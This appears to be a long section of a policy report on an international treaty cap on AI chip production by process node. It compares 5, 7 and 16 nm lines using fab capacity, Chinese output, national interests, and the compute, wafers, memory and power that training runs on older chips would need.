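Fabs measure their capacity in wafers a month. Multiplying a fab's capacity by the number of H100-equivalents on each wafer gives the most AI compute it could make in a month. To compare the three lines, a regulator needs to know how many wafers a month the fabs that each line leaves uncapped can process. The regulator also needs to know who owns those fabs, because each line restricts some countries more than others and the countries have to agree on which line to use.

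Many chipmakers report capacity in 8-inch (200 mm) wafers even when most of their business is in 12-inch (300 mm) ones. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so dividing an 8-inch figure by 2.25 converts it to 300 mm equivalents. All capacity figures below are in 300 mm equivalents unless otherwise noted.

### World capacity by node

SEMI, the trade association for chip-factory suppliers, estimated in June 2025 that world capacity at 7 nm and more advanced nodes was 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, and forecast that it would reach 1.4 million by 2028, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*. It expected this capacity to pass 1 million in 2026 (SemiMedia, *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028*, 2025). SEMI also forecast that all 300 mm fabs together would grow 7% a year to reach 11.1 million wafers a month by 2028, which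 implies about 8.5 million at the end of 2024 (11.1 ÷ 1.07^4). A 7 nm line would therefore have covered about a tenth of the world's 300 mm capacity in 2024, and would cover about an eighth in 2028 if the forecasts hold.

SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 fabs and production lines, including pilot lines, and now forecasts slightly faster growth, of about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. Fabs that use 200 mm wafers, nearly all on nodes much older than 28 nm, add about 3.5 million wafers a month, according to the 2026 forecast in SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026). Across all wafer sizes, SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers more than 1,600 fabs, some still planned, while AI chip production uses fewer than 20 fabs.

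Most of those 1,600 could not make a useful AI processor. Many make memory, which complicates any count by nanometres. The OECD finds that almost 80% of South Korea's wafer capacity lies between 6 nm and 22 nm, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there. A memory fab prints dense arrays of identical cells and would need a different process and much new equipment to print processors. SEMI's 300 mm total therefore overstates the capacity that could escape a cap.

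TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, mostly tracks foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. It projected a ratio of about 7 to 3 between mature capacity (28 nm and older) and advanced capacity (16 nm and newer) from 2023 to 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). By that projection, a line at 16 nm would cover about 30% of foundry capacity.

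Free public figures rarely go into more detail than this. They seldom separate the 5 nm class from 7 nm, and they don't give the 10 nm or 16 nm class firm by firm. One exception is TSMC's target of 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, reported by Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. That is about a sixth of the total SEMI forecasts for 2026 at 7 nm and more advanced nodes. A treaty body could fill many of the gaps by buying SEMI's fab-by-fab 300 mm data, which costs non-members $7,200 a copy, but it would still need inspectors to check what the fabs report.

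| Node band | Capacity, wafers a month | Main owners | Where the fabs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm class and more advanced | Not separate from the next row | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, US, Ireland |
| 7/6 nm | About 1 million in 2026, with the row above (forecast) | The same three and SMIC | Also China and Israel |
| 10 nm | No public figure | Samsung, Intel | No new countries |
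| 16 nm class | No public figure by firm | Also GlobalFoundries and, in small volume, UMC | Also Japan, with a German fab under construction |
| 20 to 28 nm | No public total | Also Hua Hong, STMicroelectronics and others | Also Singapore and France |
| Older than 28 nm | About 3.5 million in 200 mm fabs alone (2026 forecast) | Hundreds of fabs, many owned by makers of power and analogue chips | Every chipmaking region |

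Three companies make 5 nm class chips in volume, and a fourth, Japan's Rapidus, is trying to start at 2 nm. A 7 nm line adds one important owner, SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), the largest chipmaker in mainland China. A 16 nm line adds GlobalFoundries in New York state and a number of older plants owned by TSMC, Samsung and Intel. It also covers TSMC's fab in Nanjing, so inspectors would need China's permission to enter a Taiwanese company's plant. A 28 nm line covers a long list of fabs, including many whose main customers are carmakers and appliance makers.

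Wafer counts overstate the threat from mature nodes. At 1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents a wafer, a fab would have to process 100,000 wafers at 28 nm to match the peak arithmetic of 7,000 to 18,000 wafers at 7 nm. Of the nodes that at least one of the three lines would leave uncapped, only those from 7 nm back to the 16 nm class can make competitive AI chips today, so who owns those fabs matters most for the choice of line.

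### China's expansion at mature nodes

China has been adding mature capacity faster than anyone else. SMIC could process 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese press account of its results. That is 496,000 wafers a month in 300 mm equivalents, up from about 453,000 a year earlier. SMIC added 50,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2025 and planned to add 40,000 more in 2026, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026), which cites Reuters.

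Not all of SMIC's capacity is for 300 mm wafers. MForum.ru roughly estimated the 300 mm portion at 350,000 to 420,000 actual wafers a month in early 2026. That fits the company's accounts, in which 300 mm wafers bring in 79% of wafer revenue. 凤凰网 calculates an average sale price of about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or roughly $2,270 for a 300 mm wafer. That is well below the $3,984 that Khan and Mann estimated for a 16 nm wafer in 2020, so most of SMIC's capacity must be at 28 nm or older.

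Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, bought Huali Microelectronics in the third quarter of 2026 and now gets 71% of its revenue from 300 mm wafers, according to *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* (Feng, 2026). It has specialised in mature nodes and is now expanding at 28 nm and 22 nm with technical help from Huawei. Nexchip makes chips that drive displays and read image sensors, mostly at 90 nm and older. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the industry's growth in 300 mm mature capacity, according to *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (TrendForce, 2026).

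Estimates of China's share of the world's mature output vary a good deal. In October 2023, TrendForce forecast that China would rise from 29% of mature capacity that year to 33% in 2027. Two months later it forecast 39%, Business Wire reported. *Thin Ice* (2024), by the US research firm Rhodium Group, puts China at 31% of mature output at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. The US Trade Representative (USTR) projected that China would have about half of the world's capacity for "foundational" logic chips by 2029, according to *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), by the law firm Thompson Hine. The consultancy Yole gives lower figures, reported by SemiMedia, but counts foundry capacity at every node. Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* also gives a lower estimate, but covers only 28nm. The newest estimate,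 from the US Congressional Research Service and summarised by Legis1, is a third.

| Source | What it counts | China's recent share | China's forecast share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechPowerUp, from TrendForce | Mature capacity | 29% in 2023 | 33% in 2027 |
| Rhodium Group | Mature output, with a TrendForce capacity forecast | 31% at the end of 2023 | 39% in 2027 |
| Thompson Hine, from the USTR | Foundational logic capacity | Not given | About 50% in 2029 |
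| Liang | 28 nm foundry capacity | Not given | 31% in 2027 |
| Legis1, from the Congressional Research Service | Mature-node chips | About 33% in 2026 | Not given |
| SemiMedia, from Yole | Foundry capacity at all nodes | 21% in 2024 | 30% in 2030 |

A current share of about a third looks solid. The forecast of half deserves more caution, because the USTR made it when opening a trade case against China.

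Estimates of China's total capacity also conflict. SemiMedia quotes a SEMI figure of 8.85 million wafers a month for 2024, up 15% after 18 new fabs opened. These must be 200 mm equivalents, since 8.85 million 300 mm wafers would exceed the world's 300 mm capacity that year. The figure converts to 3.9 million 300 mm equivalents, but MForum.ru attributes to SEMI a total of only 2.4 million for early 2026. The smaller number may leave out 200 mm fabs. Both probably include foreign-owned memory plants in China, which a logic-chip rule wouldn't cover.

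### State money and stockpiled equipment

Rhodium Group estimates that the Chinese state put more than $150 billion into chipmaking over a decade, beginning with the "Big Fund", a national investment fund, in 2014. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, SIA (2025), lists the other channels: equity from ministries and state-owned firms, cheap loans from state banks, grants, tax breaks, low utility rates and free or discounted land. It argues that this support keeps firms going even with no prospect of profit. SIA represents those firms' competitors and was writing to the US government about China's trade practices, so it had an interest in the claim. However, SMIC's accounts show spending that few unsubsidised companies could sustain.

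SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports spending of $8.4 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, against revenue of $9.3 billion. From 2021 to 2025, the company spent $34.0 billion on plant and equipment and had revenue of $36.4 billion. Direct government funding was only $223 million in 2025. Minority investors, including the state's chip funds, provide much more of the outside money and hold $13.6 billion of the group's $35.0 billion in equity.

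Some of the equipment is still idle. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts early in 2026 that the company had bought some key machines in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so those machines might not form production lines that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. China's capacity could therefore keep growing for some time after a treaty cap took effect or exporters cut off supplies. Nobody outside the company knows how many wafers the stored machines could add or at which nodes.

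China is also learning to make the older kind of machine itself. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, relays a claim by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment that its dry lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. A dry machine has air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps its numerical aperture below 1. The narrowest line it can print is therefore about 48 nm (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1), and its patterns can repeat no more often than every 96 nm. That is slightly too coarse for the finest wires on a 28 nm chip, which repeat every 90 nm. For 16 nm and 7 nm, Chinese fabs still depend on imported machines that put water between the lens and the wafer. Export controls are likely to weaken first at the mature nodes, where a cap depends on them least.

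### Prices and idle capacity

For two years, observers expected China's new fabs to flood the market. Rhodium Group describes a price war in late 2023, in which SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip won customers with lower prices and foreign competitors reportedly cut theirs by 10% to 30%. Late in 2024 Zhao said the industry was using about 70% of its capacity, against an optimum of 85%, and spoke of "significant overcapacity", according to Evertiq. TrendForce expected utilisation of mature equipment to recover only to just above 75% in 2025, with prices still under pressure (Taipei Times, 2024).

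That has reversed. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and had told customers in the summer to expect higher prices. TrendForce links the change to demand for the power chips that feed AI servers and to TSMC's plan to cut its mature 300 mm capacity over one to three years. In *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026), TrendForce expects mature-node prices to keep rising into 2027. Ma reports that, according to Zhao, the prevailing industry view is that a severe shortage will begin in 2027 and last until at least the middle of 2028.

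The reversal matters for a cap because idle fabs would be the cheapest source of uncapped AI chips. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* put world demand at 8.7 million wafers a month in 2025. SEMI's figures imply a capacity of about 12.5 million wafers a month that year (9.1 million for 300 mm and 3.4 million for 200 mm), so roughly 30% stood idle, though much of that was in memory or in very old processes. In 2026, by contrast, a mature fab that took on AI work would usually have to turn another customer away.

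Full order books would slow evasion but probably wouldn't stop it. A 12 nm wafer holds about 44 working V100-class dies. If a cap made each die worth even $1,000 to a buyer, the wafer would bring in $44,000, about eleven times the price Khan and Mann give for a 16 nm wafer. A fab owner offered that much would make room for the order by displacing current customers.

### China's output at 7 nm and 14 nm

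The Chinese capacity that could make competitive AI chips is much smaller than the mature-node total, and estimates of it vary more. Nikkei reported in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month with 7 nm and 5 nm class technology. The research firm SemiAnalysis modelled SMIC as approaching 50,000 a month on advanced nodes in 2025. The investment bank UBS put China's total at 28 nm and more advanced nodes at 30,000 to 50,000 a month, which would make the 7 nm part smaller still. The UBS figure looks too low, given how quickly Chinese foundries have expanded at 28 nm.

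SMIC's accounts allow a rough check. Its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3.06 billion. At Khan and Mann's price of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would have brought in 18% of that revenue, and 50,000 would have brought in 46%. But according to 凤凰网, about 67% of SMIC's wafer revenue comes from consumer electronics, industrial and automotive chips, and connected devices, which rarely need 7 nm. The other 33% comes from phones, computers and tablets. Even if all of that 33% came from 7 nm chips, it would equal the revenue from only about 36,000 wafers a month.

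This check is rough because SMIC might book AI processors under another heading, and its 7 nm price could differ from TSMC's. A higher price would lower the 36,000 figure. The gap could also narrow if SemiAnalysis's "advanced nodes" include 14 nm. On balance, 20,000 to 35,000 is better supported than 50,000, which a regulator could use as a cautious upper bound.

SMIC is the only Chinese company that makes 7 nm class chips in volume, and Huawei's Ascend AI processors are the best-known chips it makes on those lines. There is a long queue for this capacity, and phone processors take up some of it. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that it is a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

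Nikkei's sources say Chinese planners want far more, with a target of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm within one to two years and an extra 500,000 by 2030. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) adds that Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei are also expanding or trying to start advanced production, in some cases at what Nikkei calls the 5 nm "performance level". The 2030 target would equal SMIC's present capacity across all nodes and more than a third of the 1.4 million wafers a month that SEMI forecasts worldwide at 7 nm and below in 2028. It is better read as an ambition than a forecast, because Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines and some of SMIC's existing machines still lack supporting equipment. The 100,000 target is less far-fetched but would still mean at least a fivefold increase on Nikkei's starting figure.

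The three lines divide this output as follows. SMIC does not publish its 14 nm capacity.

| Line | Chinese fabs the cap reaches | Chinese output left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | Almost none today; any future 5 nm lines | SMIC's 7 nm and 14 nm output and everything older |
| 7 nm | SMIC's 7 nm lines | SMIC's 14 nm output and everything older |
| 16 nm | SMIC's 7 nm and 14 nm lines and TSMC's Nanjing fab | 28 nm and older, about a third of world mature output |

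Moving the line from 5 nm to 7 nm takes away nearly all of China's domestic supply of competitive AI chips. Moving it on to 16 nm takes away much less, because few designers have reason to use 14 nm while they can get 7 nm. But it keeps SMIC from falling back on selling AI chips made at 14 nm once its 7 nm production is capped.

Moving the line from 5 nm to 16 nm reduces the total uncapped compute but raises China's share of the uncapped capacity. A 5 nm line leaves a large pool of 7 nm capacity uncapped, much of it owned by TSMC. A 16 nm line leaves only slow nodes uncapped, and China's share is largest there. A government worried about total uncapped compute would want the 16 nm line, while one worried mainly about a rival's relative position might see that line as leaving China an advantage. The first concern should probably carry more weight, since a 28 nm wafer supplies so little arithmetic,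 though a build-out on the Chinese scale would need watching.

### Which line each government would probably want

No government appears to have said which node it would accept, so the preferences here are inferred from who owns the fabs. This assumes that a cap limits only AI chips and leaves ordinary processors made in the same fabs legal.

China would probably press for a 5 nm line, which would cap the American-designed chips that TSMC makes but not SMIC's 7 nm output. Beijing would object most to a 7 nm line if quotas followed present output, because China would then get 2% to 5% of world capacity at 7 nm and below (20,000 to 50,000 wafers out of about a million). In return for accepting that line, it would probably ask for concessions such as a larger quota than its output justifies or guaranteed access to foreign chips. It might then not fight hard over 16 nm, since the mature fabs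 that have received most of its investment would remain uncapped.

The United States could hardly accept a 5 nm line, because its companies design most of the chips that the line would cap and its export controls exist largely to stop China from making its own. It would probably insist on a line at 7 nm or higher. A 16 nm line would be familiar, since the 2022 US export controls already treat logic chips at 16/14 nm and below as advanced, but it would also bring inspectors to GlobalFoundries and to older Intel and Samsung fabs in the United States.

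American negotiators might even ask for a line that covers nodes older than 16 nm, to slow China's mature-node build-out. The U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) investigated China's mature-node chips and ruled in December 2025 that China's policies were grounds for trade sanctions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) set a tariff of 0% on Chinese chips, rising in June 2027 to a rate USTR has yet to announce. Using a compute cap this way would be a mistake if the negotiators wanted an agreement, because it would give China good reason to treat the whole cap as a trade measure.

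Taiwan has interests on both sides. TrendForce expects it to hold about 55% of the world's advanced capacity in 2030 and the United States about 28% (SemiMedia, *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%*, 2025), so any line restricts TSMC more than anyone else. A 5 nm line would let TSMC sell AI chips from its 7 nm fabs at scarcity prices, but SMIC would gain from the same scarcity. TSMC would also want to keep inspectors out of as many fabs as possible, which is another reason for it to prefer a narrow line. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so a treaty would need some other way to bind it.

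South Korea would care more about the rule's wording. Samsung makes 5 nm and 7 nm class processors, so every line would cover it. But a 16 nm line that didn't specify logic chips could also cover the memory fabs that make up most of the country's capacity. South Korea would probably accept 16 nm if the rule excluded memory, although HBM might need a separate control.

A 7 nm line would cover few of the fabs now in Japan and Europe, while a 16 nm line would also cover several new ones. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto and its planned one in Dresden both include 16 nm class processes and are meant to serve carmakers, among other customers. IDC forecasts that foundry capacity will grow by about 10% a year in Japan and 6.3% in Europe from 2025 to 2029, much of it with public subsidy, compared with 2.8% in Taiwan. Japanese and European governments would therefore probably favour 7 nm, unless inspections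 at 16 nm were light enough not to put off investors. Countries with only mature fabs, such as Singapore and Malaysia, would have little at stake in the choice among the three lines.

The main dispute would probably be whether to draw the line at 5 nm or 7 nm, which would affect a few tens of thousands of wafers a month in one company's fabs. That quantity is growing. If China reached 100,000 wafers a month, a 7 nm line would take away two to five times as much Chinese output as it would today, and Beijing would demand correspondingly more in return for agreeing to it.

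## Working out what the uncapped compute could train

The number of chips a training run needs comes from one multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips actually achieve, after time lost waiting for memory and for each other and restarting after failures. These estimates assume 35% utilisation for 100 days, which is a realistic length for a large run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current flagship model took 90 to 120 days to train. On these assumptions, one V100 performs 125 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.8 × 10^20 operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training, therefore takes about 2,650 V100s.

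Under a 16 nm line, the best uncapped node is in practice 28 nm, which has no modern training chip. Nvidia's K80 comes closest, and the run would take about 38,000 of those cards. A V100 adapted to 28 nm would do better. The original V100 is 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as the adapted chip would be, depending on how much heat limits the adapted chip, so the run would need 5,800 to 14,800 adapted chips.

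| | H100 | A100 | V100 | Hypothetical 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that leave it uncapped | None | 5 nm | 5 nm and 7 nm | All three |
| Chips for 10^24 FLOP | 330 | 1,060 | 2,650 | 5,800 to 14,800 |
| Wafers, at 44 working dies each | 8 | 24 | 60 | 130 to 340 |
| Power of the chips (MW) | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| Chips for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 167,000 | 530,000 | 1.3 million | 2.9 to 7.4 million |
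| Wafers, at 44 working dies each | 3,800 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 66,000 to 168,000 |
| Power of the chips (MW) | 117 | 212 | 397 | 870 |

Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation give 130 H100s rather than 330. The V100 has no 8-bit mode suitable for training, so at 50% utilisation over a 90-day run, the number of V100s would fall only to about 2,060.

A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Training for a year instead of 100 days would require only about 725 V100s. Epoch AI finds that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Competitors would overtake a frontier developer that took too long, but a developer evading a treaty might not have that reason to hurry.

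### What developers have already trained on older chips

Developers trained some of the best-known models of 2020 on 16 nm class chips. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The run lasted 920 hours and took about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Each TPU v3 peaks at 123 trillion operations a second, so the utilisation was:

6.3 × 10^23 ÷ (4,096 × 1.23 × 10^14 × 920 × 3,600) ≈ 38%

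OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 on V100s. Google engineers later estimated that the run took 10,000 V100s about 15 days, which implies a utilisation of only 20%. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would need about 4,600 V100s, instead of 2,650 at 35%. A utilisation of 35% is attainable on this class of chip, but a less skilled team might need nearly twice as many chips.

Neither model reached 10^24 FLOP, though Gopher got more than halfway. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips explains that developers moved on because newer chips offered more computation per dollar and per watt. From the V100 onward, the last frontier model trained on a given chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release. A cap would remove that reason for moving on. The range these chips cover is also useful. By 2024 Epoch AI had counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers had published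 the weights of almost half of them, and most of those had taken less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

Much larger training runs have used 7 nm-class chips. Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-4's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, also runs on Ascend chips, and Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July 2026, Horinger has about 77,000. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, it could complete a run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, eleven times the size of GPT-4's. If the cap's line were set at 5 nm, Huawei could keep making chips for more data centres like Horinger.

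### Wafers at the scale of the frontier

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) reports that the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published a figure, but Astra's hardware is consistent with that estimate. Its 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs each peak at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 35% utilisation they would perform about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A 10^27 run would need twice the hardware shown in the lower half of the table.

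Even at this scale, wafer supply would be only a small obstacle. The 1.3 million V100s for a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 30,000 wafers, or 6% of what SMIC can process in a month across all its nodes. The 530,000 A100s would take 12,000 wafers, which is between a third and three-fifths of SMIC's monthly 7 nm output of 20,000 to 35,000 wafers. Only the 28 nm case would take a noticeable number of wafers, up to a third of SMIC's total monthly capacity.

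A 10^24 run needs few wafers compared with a fab's output. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month can process the 60 it needs in just over two hours. At a 10% yield instead of 70%, the run would still need only about 420.

### Memory and packaging

Processors are a small part of the supply problem for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, but over 90% of the HBM and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

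HBM has become the tighter of the two. Micron, one of its three main makers, put the world market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. It also reports that some customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on components.

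Packaging capacity has expanded faster. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. (These wafers connect the processor to its memory and are not processor wafers.) TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, with the shortfall in supply narrowing from about 20% to 10% over the year. TrendForce's April report, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), was less optimistic and described a continuing shortage that had spread to packaging equipment and materials.

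A V100 carries four HBM stacks and an A100 five, so a maker of uncapped chips would need about 10,600 stacks for a 10^24 FLOP training run on V100s, or 5,300 on A100s. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 5.3 million stacks on V100s or 2.6 million on A100s. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before US export controls closed off that market. Those stacks would have been enough for a run the size of Grok 4's on V100-class chips, although the buyers have probably used many of them since.

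Packaging gives a similar result. If a V100 package takes up about 1,400 mm², a packaging wafer holds roughly 30, and 1.3 million chips need about 44,000 wafers. TSMC supplied around 600,000 packaging wafers for chips shipped in 2025.

The current HBM shortage would also ease under a cap, because demand for the capped chips is causing it. If a treaty halved the output of 5 nm class AI chips, memory makers would look for other buyers for their HBM, including makers of uncapped chips. HBM supply would constrain uncapped production only if the treaty limited HBM as well. That would be practical for now because so few companies make it, although the Chinese memory maker CXMT is developing its own HBM.

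### Designs that avoid HBM

A control on HBM would give designers a reason to do without it. Tam and colleagues did so with Sunrise, a 40 nm chip that sits face to face on a die of ordinary memory. By their own estimates, this method makes about a million connections per square millimetre, compared with 12,000 for the vertical wires inside an HBM stack and 86 for the flat connections in a package like CoWoS. They also estimate that, because the connections are short, moving a bit takes only 0.02 picojoules, compared with 0.55 through the HBM stack's wires and 2.17 through the package's flat connections.

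As a result, Sunrise reads its memory at 1.8 trillion bytes a second, twice as fast as a V100. But a die as large as the V100's would have only about 4 GB of memory on the same design, compared with the V100's 16 or 32 GB, so a 10^24 run would have to spread a large model across many more chips. Stacking several layers of memory would increase capacity, as would using a denser process than the 38 nm one used for Sunrise's memory die.

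In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and senior figure in China's semiconductor association, made the more ambitious claim that 14 nm processors bonded to 18 nm ordinary memory could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips. His claim was about the design's potential and should carry little weight until someone independently tests a finished chip. But the method is sound in principle, and a 7 nm line would leave both the processor and the memory uncapped.

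At 28 nm, a developer could do without any of this. The K80 uses the same kind of memory as gaming cards and needs no advanced packaging. The 38,000 cards needed for a 10^24 run would draw about 11 MW. That is expensive and wasteful, but a company or a small state could easily manage it.

### Networking, power and software

The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so using more, weaker chips puts more load on the network. The V100's links carry 300 GB a second and the H100's carry 900, but the V100 has more than twice as much bandwidth relative to its computing speed. V100s are therefore well connected inside a server, and the difficulty is connecting thousands of servers.

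OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company first trained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A run the size of Grok 4's on V100s would need thirteen times that many. Failures alone would make this very hard. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 2,650 V100s would fail about every 19 hours, which is manageable, but a cluster of 1.3 million would fail about every two minutes. If the whole run had to restart after each failure, it would never finish. A developer would have to split the work among many loosely connected groups of chips, which nobody has shown to work at this size.

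Power limits what a developer can hide more than what it can do. Infobae multiplies the power of Nvidia's racks by 1.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment, and reaches about 1.2 GW for the 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia's chief executive expects the next OpenAI model to need. With the same allowance, V100s would draw about 600 MW for a run the size of Grok 4's and 1.2 GW for one the size of Astra's. The larger figure is about what Epoch AI lists for Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest AI data centres in the world. A government could build a site that size but couldn't hide it. A 10^24 run on 2,650 V100s would draw 1.2 MW, roughly as much as a thousand American homes and less than many ordinary data centres and factories.

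Training software would be easier to get running on old Nvidia chips than on a new design. Developers have trained large models on V100s, and the methods are public, though they would have to adapt most current training code because it uses a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which the V100 lacks. A start-up with a new 28 nm or 14 nm chip would have to write far more software, including the programs that translate a model into instructions for the chip. Huawei did this for its Ascend chips over several years. Anyone trying to evade a cap on 16 nm production would need time and engineers as well as money, since no proven design or software exists for large-scale training at 28 nm.

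### How better algorithms change the answer

These estimates hold the size of the run fixed, but the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find better ways to design models, choose data and set up training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues use, four years of improvement would cut that by a factor of 3^4, or 81, to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If the estimate is right, the V100s that trained GPT-3 in 2020 could now train a model as capable as GPT-4.

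Published models offer a rough check on the rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, and is more capable than the original GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. That is about a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4, a reduction of about 1.8-fold a year. The true rate should be higher, because the newer model is also better. But OpenAI had stronger internal models to draw on when it trained gpt-oss, and the 5 × 10^24 figure excludes the compute used for those.

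The difference between 1.8 and 3 matters a great deal over the life of a treaty. If efficiency triples each year, then in a little over six years a 10^24 run would match a 10^27 run that uses today's methods. If it grows 1.8-fold each year, that would take almost twelve years.

A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. Leading AI companies spend much of their compute on experiments to find out which training methods work, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and with fewer chips they could run fewer experiments. The article also describes Grok 4 as having the largest pretraining run to date, yet testers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers blame a lack of algorithmic improvements. So an evader with old chips but up-to-date methods could be a bigger worry than the hardware figures suggest. Methods published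 before the treaty would remain available to everyone, wherever the node line is set.

### Each line against the two aims

None of the three lines alone can keep everyone below 10^24 FLOP. A 5 nm line is the weakest, because anyone who can buy 1,060 A100-class chips can do a training run of that size, and Huawei already makes chips of that class in large numbers. Under a 7 nm line, an evader would need 2,650 V100-class chips, which is a small order for a fab and a manageable cluster for a team with the skills OpenAI and DeepMind had in 2020.

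A 16 nm line is a real improvement for this aim, more because an evader would lack a ready 28 nm training chip design than because 28 nm chips are slower. The 130 to 340 wafers needed are still a trivial amount. But the evader would first have to design such a chip, spending perhaps $60 million and taking a year or more, or assemble tens of thousands of K80-class cards. That would stop most companies and criminal groups but not a determined state, and it would stop fewer each year as algorithms improved. A treaty with this aim would need to track uncapped AI chips after they leave the fab, wherever the line was set.

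Whether a cap slows the frontier depends on the total supply of chips. Suppose AI chipmakers took 100,000 wafers a month on the best uncapped node. Chinese planners reportedly want to reach that output at 7 nm and 5 nm within two years, and it is about a tenth of the world's capacity at 7 nm and more advanced nodes. A year's supply, 1.2 million wafers, would make 53 million chips.

| | 5 nm line (A100-class chips) | 7 nm line (V100-class chips) | 16 nm line (28 nm chips) |
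|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in a year | 17 million | 7 million | 1.2 to 3 million |
| Power of the chips (GW) | 21 | 16 | 6 to 16 |
| HBM stacks, if used as in the original chips | 264 million | 211 million | 211 million |

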